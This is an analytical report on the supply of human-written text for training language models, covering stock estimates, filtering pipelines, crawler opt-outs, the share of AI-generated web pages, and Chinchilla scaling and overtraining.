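The size of Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade with no clear trend, which is odd because the number of internet users was still growing by 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. In a 2006 article quoted by History of Information, Kevin Kelly counted 100 billion public web pages. Growth from there to 250 billion in 2024 would be 5% a year, but the low end of the 2024 range is also 100 billion, which would mean no growth.

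Villalobos and colleagues offer several explanations. Google may keep its index at a fixed size to save money, dropping the least useful pages as better ones appear. Both Google and Common Crawl may miss much of the web in non-Western countries, where most new users live. Or pages may be disappearing about as fast as people create them.

Vanishing pages would change the long-run behaviour of the stock. If people add F words a year and a fraction δ of the stock disappears, growth stops when the losses equal the additions:

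δ·S = F, so S = F/δ

The studies the researchers cite mostly find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. With 150 trillion new words a year, the stock would level off at 7,500 trillion words if 2% disappeared annually, and at about 940 trillion if 16% did. Half of any year's pages would be gone after 34 years at the 2% rate and after four years at the 16% rate. These figures overstate the loss, because some pages only move to a new address. Common Crawl and similar archives also keep copies of pages that have gone offline, so the text available for training can keep growing after the live web has stopped growing.

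The number of Facebook users also stayed roughly the same for the ten years before the 2024 estimate, and the number of Twitter users for twelve. If users kept posting at the same rate, each platform's stock of text grew linearly over that time. The estimates rely on an assumed constant rate rather than yearly measurements, so they would miss a shift from public posts to private chats.

### Pictures and video as text

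Villalobos and colleagues converted photographs to text tokens by taking the geometric mean of a low and a high figure. One study found that an image carries at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while image-reading software often uses hundreds of tokens per image. The geometric mean of 3 and 300 is 30. At 30 tokens each, the 300 trillion tokens for images match about a trillion photographs a year for ten years. This counts photographs taken, many of which never leave the owner's phone.

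The video estimate assumes that each second is one image worth 30 tokens. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 0.95 trillion seconds a year. Ten years of uploads at that rate would be worth about 280 trillion tokens. YouTube has 7% of web traffic, so scaling up to all video gives about 4,100 trillion tokens. The published figure is 1,350 trillion, about a third of this, which is what the same calculation gives at 10 tokens per second instead of 30.

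Neither figure measures writing, but the words spoken in videos are closer to it. At 150 words a minute, speech produces about 3 tokens a second. The 2022 paper assumed that 5% to 50% of YouTube's hours contain speech. Applying that range to all video gives roughly 20 to 210 trillion tokens, well below the indexed web's total.

The amount of video can also grow without more people or more talk. Manufacturers made seven billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would produce more than a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Astronomy and genomics produce even more data, equivalent to about a million trillion tokens, but this data is noisy and highly repetitive, and it is unclear whether training on it would help a language model.

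### Private text

Search engines can't reach most of what people write on Facebook or in messages. To estimate the text on closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the number of users by posts per user and post length, then divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic. They included Reddit, which is public, as a check. Several of these calculations don't reproduce the published totals, so the table shows both the calculated and published figures, in trillions of tokens.

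| Platform | Published stock | Recalculated stock | Traffic share | Total implied by published stock | Total implied by recalculated stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 68 | 3.6% | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Instagram | 8 | 4 | 1.5% | 580 | 280 |
| Twitter | 17 | 12 | 1.3% | 1,370 | 920 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.44% | 140 | 8 |
| Geometric mean | | | | 760 | 250 |

Most of the gap comes from Reddit, where either the daily counts of posts and comments or the yearly total must be a misprint. The researchers say their results are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and 250 is within that margin. A bigger problem is that they assume a platform's share of traffic equals its share of text. If it did, the totals calculated from each platform would be about the same, but even the published totals differ by a factor of twenty.

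Messaging apps probably hold more text. In 2020 Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day, and the average message in a WhatsApp sample had 5.66 words. The paper converts this to 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. This correction raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion, or half the size of the indexed web.

For email, the researchers started from about 100 trillion emails a year and assumed that 10% are unique and average 50 words. This gives 500 trillion words, or 625 trillion tokens. They compared this figure, which covers only one year of email, with the total text accumulated on closed platforms.

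The writers-times-words model helps check both figures. Spread over roughly five billion internet users, the messages come to about 41,000 words per person a year, which is plausible. The emails come to 100,000 words, equal to the 2022 paper's upper limit for everything a person writes. Either many of the "unique" emails are receipts, alerts and other automatic messages, or the 10% figure is too high.

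The amount of text in company documents is harder to estimate. In Lyman and Varian's table for 1999, original office documents on paper took up 19 to 24 times as much space as new books. If that ratio still held, the current output of new books would imply roughly 6 to 12 trillion tokens of office documents a year. The true figure is probably higher, because many office files are now never printed.

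With private text included, the total could reach about 3,000 trillion tokens, similar to the estimate for the whole web. Villalobos and colleagues still exclude this total from the supply for training. Users wrote their messages without expecting a company to train AI on them, so using them would seriously breach their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The data is also split among competing companies, which are unlikely to pool it. These are good reasons to exclude the total, but a single platform could still train on its own users' posts. The researchers also expect social media posts to be of lower quality than ordinary web pages.

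### From raw text to the effective stock

In Epoch AI's main estimate for 2024, Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted this figure for quality and repeated use, and it is smaller than the indexed web.

Removing poor text shrinks the stock, while training on the same text several times multiplies its effective size by two to five. Between 12% and 29% of the raw text must be good enough to use for 510 trillion raw tokens to become 300 trillion. The 300 trillion tokens therefore include only about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, and the rest is repetition.

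The 2022 paper estimated that there were 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 11 trillion tokens. It added up digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code, then assumed that these make up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text, as they did in the training datasets of the time. By 2024, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five. People went on writing at much the same pace, but the estimate grew almost thirtyfold in two years because researchers changed what they counted.

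The range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens is also wide compared with any likely growth. At 7% a year, the stock would have grown by about 15% since the 2024 estimate and would take 34 years to grow tenfold.

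## How much of the public text can be used for training

Epoch AI's estimates imply that between 12% and 29% of the raw text on the indexed web is good enough to train on. Companies rarely publish how they select their training text, but several open projects do, and their results give a rough check on that share.

### From raw pages to a training set

Most open datasets start with Common Crawl's snapshots of the web. Each page is stored as HTML, so a program must extract the main text and leave out menus, adverts and footers. Many developers use Resiliparse for this. *CORTEX* (2026) cites a finding that it is about eight times as fast as Trafilatura, another extractor, and yields training text of similar quality. Another program identifies the language, and simple rules then remove pages that are very short, consist largely of symbols or keep repeating the same lines.

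*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open language model, gives page counts for each step in building the model's English web dataset, part of the Dolma 3 collection. The dataset draws on 104 web snapshots taken up to the end of 2024.

| Step | Pages left (billions) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 252.6 | |
| Filter by rules and language | 38.8 | 15% |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 | 33% |
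| Remove near-copies | 9.8 | 77% |
| Remove repeated passages | 9.7 | 99% |

The last step removed few pages but 14% of the text. That left 36.5 trillion bytes, or 8.14 trillion tokens.

Dolma 3 kept only 4% of the pages, but many of the others were repeat visits to the same addresses, since each address appears more than three times on average. Epoch AI's figures, which count each address once, imply that Common Crawl contains about 59 trillion English tokens (45% of 130 trillion). Dolma 3 kept 14% of that, near the low end of the range Epoch AI's figures imply.

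Exact copies are easy to find because identical pages produce identical digital fingerprints. For near-copies, developers use a method called MinHash. Suppose two pages contain 100 distinct short phrases between them and share 80. MinHash gives every phrase a random number and records the lowest number on each page. Each of the 100 phrases is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, and the two recorded numbers match only if that phrase is one of the 80 shared, so the chance of a match is 80%. Repeating this with many sets of random numbers gives a good estimate of the overlap without comparing the full texts.

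MinHash misses pages built from the same template with different details filled in, such as salary calculators for each American state. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) looked for these by comparing pages' meanings, and removed 19% of the pages that MinHash had left. Of the pairs this method rated most similar, 37.5% were not duplicates, so it also discards some unique text. A more cautious version still got 28% wrong.

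The *Olmo 3* report gives a token count only for the final pool. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives token shares for DCLM, an older English dataset made from pre-2023 Common Crawl snapshots. The shares in the table's two middle rows come from a random sample, and the last row is the size of the published dataset.

| Text kept | Share of tokens | Tokens (trillions) |
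|---|---|---|
| All extracted text | 100% | 240 |
| English only | 28.2% | 68 |
| English text that passes all the rules | 13% | 31 |
| After deduplication and a quality classifier | 1.6% | 3.8 |

The English filter removes 172 trillion tokens, more than all the later steps together. Much of that text could train a model in other languages, but there is often little of it in each language. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a dataset built from 71 collections in Portugal's national web archive. The archive yielded 1.65 billion pages with text, which filtering rules and a first round of deduplication reduced to 148 million. Quality scoring and the removal of copies across collections then cut the text from 176 billion tokens to 41 billion, about 0.5% of Dolma 3's web text.

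### What a quality classifier measures

A quality classifier is a small program that gives each page a score. To train one, developers collect examples of text they want and text they don't. For Dolma 3, the wanted examples were mostly conversations with chatbots and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The unwanted examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The classifier learns a list of numbers for each word, averages these lists over the page to get x, and calculates

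p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where w and b are also learned from the examples. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the page belongs with the wanted examples. A page of clear explanations scores high even if it is wrong, because the formula only measures resemblance.

Newer classifiers learn from a large model's ratings. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 500,000 pages for qualities such as coherence, knowledge and reasoning, then trained a much smaller model to rate billions of pages the same way. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar system in a company's pipeline that scores factual accuracy and information density.

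Developers judge a classifier by training models on the text it selects and testing them. "High quality" therefore means text that raises test scores, and which text does so depends on the test. Li and colleagues trained identical models on 200 billion tokens from each of five datasets. FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, gave the best score on a set of elementary science questions (44.2%) but the worst on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects (28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing). The team's own dataset, CuraWeb, gave 43.9% and 47.2% on these two tests. It had the best average over ten tests, but the team chose both the selection method and the tests.

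The choice of even simple filtering rules can greatly change how much text is kept. The usual rules reject a page unless at least 80% of it is alphabetic, which removes a lot of mathematics. Li and colleagues lowered that limit to 26%, dropped or relaxed seven other rules, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. They kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion pages, whereas the usual rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

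English datasets built from the same archive therefore vary widely in size. The last column compares them with the rough figure of 59 trillion English tokens.

| Dataset | Web tokens (trillions) | Share of English text |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 18.5 | 31% |
| Dolma 3 web pool | 8.1 | 14% |
| Nemotron-CC, without synthetic text | 4.4 | 7% |
| DCLM | 3.8 | 6% |
| CuraWeb | 2.0 | 3% |

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* had 15 trillion tokens when it came out in 2024 and has since grown. It is the largest partly because it removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that Common Crawl visited in ten different months can appear ten times. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes this design. NVIDIA reports 6.3 trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC, including 1.9 trillion that a model generated. Li and colleagues sampled CuraWeb to a fixed size, so they could have made it larger.

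### Strict and loose filters

A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it, so a long training run uses it up sooner. Mohri and colleagues tested this tradeoff. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the 240 trillion and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest using the full DCLM pipeline. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the text whenever it ran out.

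The unfiltered sample gave the worst results in short runs, but in long runs it beat all five filtered versions if the model had at least 330 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, even though some of its runs lasted 100 billion tokens.

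A model with a billion parameters needed more passes through larger samples before unfiltered text gave better results than text filtered by rules. It took about one pass through the 670 million tokens (roughly 0.7 billion tokens of training), three passes through a sample of 2 billion (roughly 6 billion) and ten passes through a sample of 10 billion (roughly 100 billion).

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of 100 billion tokens would repeat them some 7,000 times. It may have done worse only because a model eventually stops learning from the same few pages. But Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with their words shuffled to the unfiltered sample. Once training was long enough, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of these mixtures than with the unfiltered sample alone. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close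 together, so a model can learn something even from very poor text.

They extend the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens and predict that using no filter would become the best choice at about 10^30 FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations), 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. This prediction is very uncertain because it extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. It also assumes that the pool contains little AI-written text.

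Filtering clearly helps at smaller computing budgets, but the best filter gets looser as computing power grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared filters that kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of pages. The best share rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOPs to 30% at 10^23. The paper's fitted formula, in which the best share grows with the fourth root of computing power, gives a smaller rise, to about 17%. The best share also rose much more slowly when the researchers kept the model the same size and only trained it for longer. According to Mohri and colleagues, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that repeating strictly filtered text can work better than using a larger set of loosely filtered text when computing power is limited.

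The amount of usable text can therefore grow even if no one writes more. If the fourth-root formula held for larger training runs, a developer with ten times the computing power could use about 1.8 times as much of the same archive.

### Crawler rules

Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and the pages each should avoid, but the file can't block a crawler that ignores it. A newspaper might exclude GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl.

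The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, examined how these rules changed for three widely used web datasets. Nature reported in December 2024 that, in the best and most-used sources, the share of tokens that crawlers were told not to collect rose from less than 3% in 2023 to 20–33% in 2024. Across all the text in the datasets, the share was only a little over 5%, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Removing 5% of Dolma 3's web pool would cut about 0.4 trillion tokens, much less than a different filter could add or remove.

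The amount of usable text also depends on which objections a developer respects. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, one of the audited datasets, and often contradicted the site's own robots.txt. Few sites mention AI training in their terms, however. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) estimated that fewer than one in a thousand sites in five European countries has terms that opt out of data mining or AI training. The share may well be different among large publishers, which supply far more text per site.

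Later surveys count sites instead of tokens, so they can't directly update the 20–33% figure, but they show the same gap between prominent sites and the rest.

| Sites | Published | Share with restrictions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 largest sources in the audited datasets | 2024 | 26.5% | Lawenda |
| Random sample of sources in the audited datasets | 2024 | 3.4% | Lawenda |
| Top million sites, GPTBot only | 2025 | 10.6% | Lawenda |
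| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | 2026 | 60% | Lawenda |
| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | 2026 | 9.1% | Lawenda |
| 3.4 million sites in five European countries | 2026 | 0.7–3.8%, by country | Lawenda |

Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that 79% of nearly 100 of the largest British and American news sites now block at least one AI training crawler. In February 2024, 61 of 106 did, or 58%. The share has probably risen, though the lists of sites and crawlers differ somewhat. The sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, most often, at 75%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots*. This affects anyone who builds a dataset from Common Crawl, including university researchers.

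The largest count for the whole web comes from the research firm Piperic, which found in November 2026 that 4.8% of 71.5 million live sites excluded GPTBot, according to Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026). Counts based on Common Crawl tend to be too low because sites that exclude its crawler drop out of its lists. Lawenda compared Common Crawl's list of Slovak sites with a random sample from the national registry and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

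### Defaults set by hosting companies

Site owners often did not write the rule that excludes a crawler. In Piperic's count, 71% of the sites that exclude GPTBot have a list of crawlers identical to one supplied by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other sites. Owners have to switch that list on, but other companies apply one automatically. In Lawenda's data, 60% to 95% of a company's sites opted out when the opt-out was on by default, and at most 2.1% did when owners had to switch it on. Defaults accounted for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list.

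One large company could restrict more text by changing a default setting than thousands of publishers could by acting separately. Roughly a fifth of the web runs through Cloudflare, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* explains that from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, both for new sites and for existing sites with free accounts that hadn't opted out. Unlike robots.txt, Cloudflare's network can refuse to deliver a page, so counts of robots.txt files miss this kind of restriction.

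One company's records suggest that access can fall very quickly. The web host Hostinger reported that GPTBot visited 84% of the 5 million sites it studied in August 2025 but 12% in November, according to Search Engine Journal's *More Sites Blocking LLM Crawling*. Hostinger attributes the drop to blocking. But the figures cover three six-day periods and count visits rather than blocks, so OpenAI may also have crawled less in November. Only 4.8% of sites excluded GPTBot through robots.txt a year later, so website owners' own rules are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

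On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to honour a single robots.txt instruction against AI training, so that site owners no longer have to list every crawler. Anthropic has begun using it and Microsoft will follow in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*. The instruction applies only to future crawling, according to Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*, so companies can keep the pages they already have. Such restrictions therefore mainly reduce the amount of new text available for training.

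### Paywalls, licences and courts

Paywalls and blocking don't keep all text out of training sets. *Terms.txt* notes that a robots.txt file can't verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot is telling the truth. Some companies collect publishers' pages without permission and sell them. At an event covered by Digiday, a manager at the Financial Times, which has a paywall, said one account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from some 700,000 IP addresses. The newspaper group Reach counted more than 100 million successful scrapes of its articles in six months. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how much of this text is used for training.

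The main AI companies' declared crawlers seem to comply better with websites' rules. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules they found.

The law differs by region. Lawenda explains that in the European Union, companies may mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable way, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. In the United States, much depends on whether training counts as fair use. The ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic concerned books. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles in December 2023. The companies were still defending themselves on fair use grounds in October 2026, The Straits Times reported.

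Publishers can also sell access. The Really Simple Licensing standard lets them state a price for crawling, and Cloudflare used to let sites charge for each crawler visit. In 2026 Cloudflare replaced this with a system in which sites are paid when their content appears in a chatbot's answer, which is a different use from training. Licences can give a company text that its competitors lack, but they add to the total available for training only if the text wasn't already public.

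If developers needed permission for everything, the supply would be much smaller. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) gathered about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed. They describe it as the largest open dataset of its kind for pretraining. It covers many languages but is only a ninth the size of the English-only FineWeb.

### How many pages AI has written

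The web also contains more and more text that people didn't write. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken since 2019. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

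| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |

These figures cover every page in the snapshot, including old pages, so the share among new pages must be higher. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which found that 74% of 900,000 new pages included AI content. Both totals can include articles that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, so neither figure is the share of text that AI produced.

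Visokay and colleagues report that Graphite, another marketing company, found that the AI share of new English articles rose sharply and then stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026. The share among all pages can still rise, because new pages gradually replace old ones. But it should rise more slowly as it approaches the share among new pages, and instead it sped up. AI text may still be spreading on pages that aren't articles, such as small companies' websites.

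### How detectors work and how often they err

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars measures how predictable a page is to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text, and needs no labelled examples. It compares that result with how predictable one model's guesses are to another, because text on some topics is hard to predict whoever writes it.

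Both detectors make many mistakes. Open Pangram was set to flag only 1% of human-written test texts as AI-generated, but it flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. It flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, possibly because of the sites' templates. It also missed many AI-generated texts, catching 72% of fully AI-generated English texts in one large test and only 36% of those in other languages in another.

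If the error rates are known, they can be corrected for. Let p be the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share flagged is then

F = p·s + (1 − p)·f

which gives

p = (F − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, and the detector flags 72% of those pages (s) and 4.5% of the others (f). It would flag 216 of the AI pages and about 32 of the others, or 24.8% of the total. The formula corrects this to the true share, 30%. If none of the pages contained AI text, the detector would still flag 45 of them.

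The correction is only as accurate as the value of s. In different tests of English text, Open Pangram caught 66% to 100% of AI texts. If 24.8% of texts are flagged, the true share would be 33% at the lowest detection rate and 21% at the highest. Visokay and colleagues give a much narrower range for their overall estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, because their model combines both detectors with several sets of test data. But the non-English test data came from 2023 AI models, and text from newer models may be harder to detect.

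The true share may well be above 24%, because two of their simplifications lower the estimate. They treat every flagged page from before 2022 as a mistake, although a few did contain AI text, and they assume that the two detectors miss different pages, although the misses overlap somewhat. The false alarm rate is better established, since a commercial detector flagged only two of the 20,100 older pages it checked.

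### A growing web with less human text

With AI, writers' time no longer limits the number of pages. In the imaginary web below, people have written 1,000 pages and add 50 a year. AI adds 10 pages in the first year, and the number it adds doubles every year after that.

| Year | Human pages | Growth | AI pages | All pages | Growth | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 5.0% | 10 | 1,060 | 6.0% | 0.9% |
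| 2 | 1,100 | 4.8% | 30 | 1,130 | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1,150 | 4.5% | 70 | 1,220 | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 4.3% | 150 | 1,350 | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 1,250 | 4.2% | 310 | 1,560 | 15.6% | 19.9% |

Human writing grows linearly throughout, but the total grows faster every year.

On the real web, the number of pages without AI text may be falling. At the latest rate, their share dropped from about 84% to 76% in a year, so the total number of pages would have to grow by about 10.5% to keep their number constant. Google's index had shown no clear growth up to 2024. But people may be writing as much as before and using AI to edit their writing.

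Developers who obey crawler rules get a higher share of AI text, because the sites most likely to exclude crawlers, such as reputable news outlets, seem to have relatively little of it. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025. Their sample comes from Common Crawl, so it leaves out sites that exclude its crawler, CCBot. Their 24% figure may therefore be too high for the web as a whole and still describe what a crawler that follows the rules can collect. Developers who want almost purely human text can use snapshots from before 2022, but that stock no longer grows.

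## How fast training demand grows and when it reaches the supply

A developer's demand for text is the number of tokens a model processes in pretraining. Training doesn't use text up, so many companies can train on the same pages and their demands don't add together. Text runs short when a single training run needs as many tokens as the effective stock. Epoch AI estimates that stock at about 300 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text.

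### What more data buys

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted a scaling law to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the extra loss from training on too little text. The team then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Researchers still name the formula after this model, calling it the Chinchilla scaling law.

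The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of about 240 of the models from the positions and colours of dots in one of that paper's charts, and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

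DeepMind's researchers confirmed the cause. They had averaged the errors over all models instead of adding them up, and the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants. Their error margins were also far too narrow, since margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new constants are uncertain too, especially B, which has a standard error of about 1,300.

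Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^−0.3658, or 0.776, so the term shrinks by 22% (18% with the 2022 constants). For Chinchilla, the new constants give

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The loss uses natural logarithms, so the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−1.9739, or 13.9%. Twice as much text would have lowered the loss to 1.9571 and raised the probability to 14.1%. DeepMind would have needed a model 1.9 times as large to get the same improvement without more text.

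| Training tokens (trillions) | Data term | Loss reduction from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.0752 | 0.0168 |
| 15 | 0.0316 | 0.0071 |
| 300 | 0.0106 | 0.0024 |

Each doubling takes twice as much additional text as the one before and lowers the loss by less. The last row is the least certain, because 300 trillion tokens is 600 times the largest dataset used to derive the formula.

### Why the best amount of data follows the square root of computing power

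Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the total computation, C, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is roughly 6ND. For Chinchilla, that is 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. The same amount of computation could train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more.

To find the best split, substitute N = C/(6D) into the scaling law and look for the D that gives the lowest loss. At that point, reading 1% more text lowers the loss by exactly as much as shrinking the model by 1% raises it:

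α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)) and N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

With the new constants, the exponents are 0.49 for data and 0.51 for model size. Both are close to one half, the value they would have if α and β were equal. The model and the dataset should therefore each grow roughly with the square root of computing power, so a developer with four times the computing power should roughly double both.

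*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the near-equality of α and β also keeps the best number of tokens per parameter almost constant as compute budgets grow. Besiroglu and colleagues put this number at about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The faulty 2022 constants imply about 70, which contradicts the results of two other methods in DeepMind's paper. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work by Bi and colleagues, who found that the best ratio is lower when the data is better.

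With 20 tokens per parameter, the rule becomes

D = √(20C/6)

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it lists, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. If all of that compute had gone into compute-optimal pretraining of an ordinary model, the model would have been trained on 41 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best dataset size should therefore grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year.

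### Overtraining

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't include the cost of running the model. A smaller model needs less computing per answer, so a developer who expects many users may prefer to train a small model on much more text than the rule specifies.

Suppose DeepMind had used Chinchilla's training compute on a model with 22 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and trained it on 4.4 trillion tokens. That is 200 tokens per parameter, or tenfold overtraining. The scaling law gives a loss of 1.988 instead of 1.974, and the model would cost less than a third as much to run.

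If k is the degree of overtraining, the rule becomes

D = √(20·k·C/6)

Tenfold overtraining thus raises the demand for text about 3.2-fold, and hundredfold overtraining raises it tenfold. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold. It trained the 8-billion-parameter version on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so that version was overtrained about 95-fold. Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter.

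Villalobos and colleagues modelled developers' revenues and costs and found that overtraining by up to 100 times could be most profitable, depending on how much usage rises when a model improves.

The ratio is harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. That is 21 tokens per parameter, or 673 per active parameter. The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes.

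### How large training sets have become

The table shows some of the largest training sets with published or widely reported sizes. The figures up to 2024 come from Epoch AI's list of models. Most of the later ones come from *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), which quotes developers' statements.

| Model | Developer | Date | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.37 |
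| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

From GPT-3 to Qwen3, training sets grew 97-fold in a little under five years, or about 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.2-fold that the square-root rule predicts. The largest training sets have grown more slowly than language datasets in general, for which Epoch AI gives 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-3's 0.37 trillion tokens would have grown to about 230 trillion by April 2025. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues found a doubling time of 15.8 months, or 1.69-fold growth a year, and in 2024 they used 2.4-fold.

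The largest disclosed training dataset hasn't grown since April 2025, though some companies have kept expanding theirs. Moonshot went from 15.5 to 30.5 trillion tokens in six months, and DeepSeek went from 14.8 trillion at the end of 2024 to 33 trillion, but both were still catching up with Meta and Alibaba. Some of the growth isn't text, since about half the tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 come from a mixture of text and images.

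One possible reason is that developers are running low on easily available text. If 12% to 29% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are usable, one pass through the archive would supply 16 to 38 trillion tokens, about as much as the largest disclosed training sets. Another possible reason is that the developers with the most computing power no longer publish their figures.

OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3's training set but not GPT-4's. Google discloses the size for its smaller open models, called Gemma, but hasn't for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2025, has no Claude or Gemini models and nothing from xAI after Grok-1. Mistral, Cohere and AI21 also withheld the figures for their large 2024 models, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. DeepSeek publishes its token counts, but its V4 report doesn't name the datasets, according to The Decoder.

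Epoch AI lists one much larger training set, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day. The larger figure is probably an estimate inferred from computing power. If it is right, one training run has already used half as many tokens as the effective stock contains.

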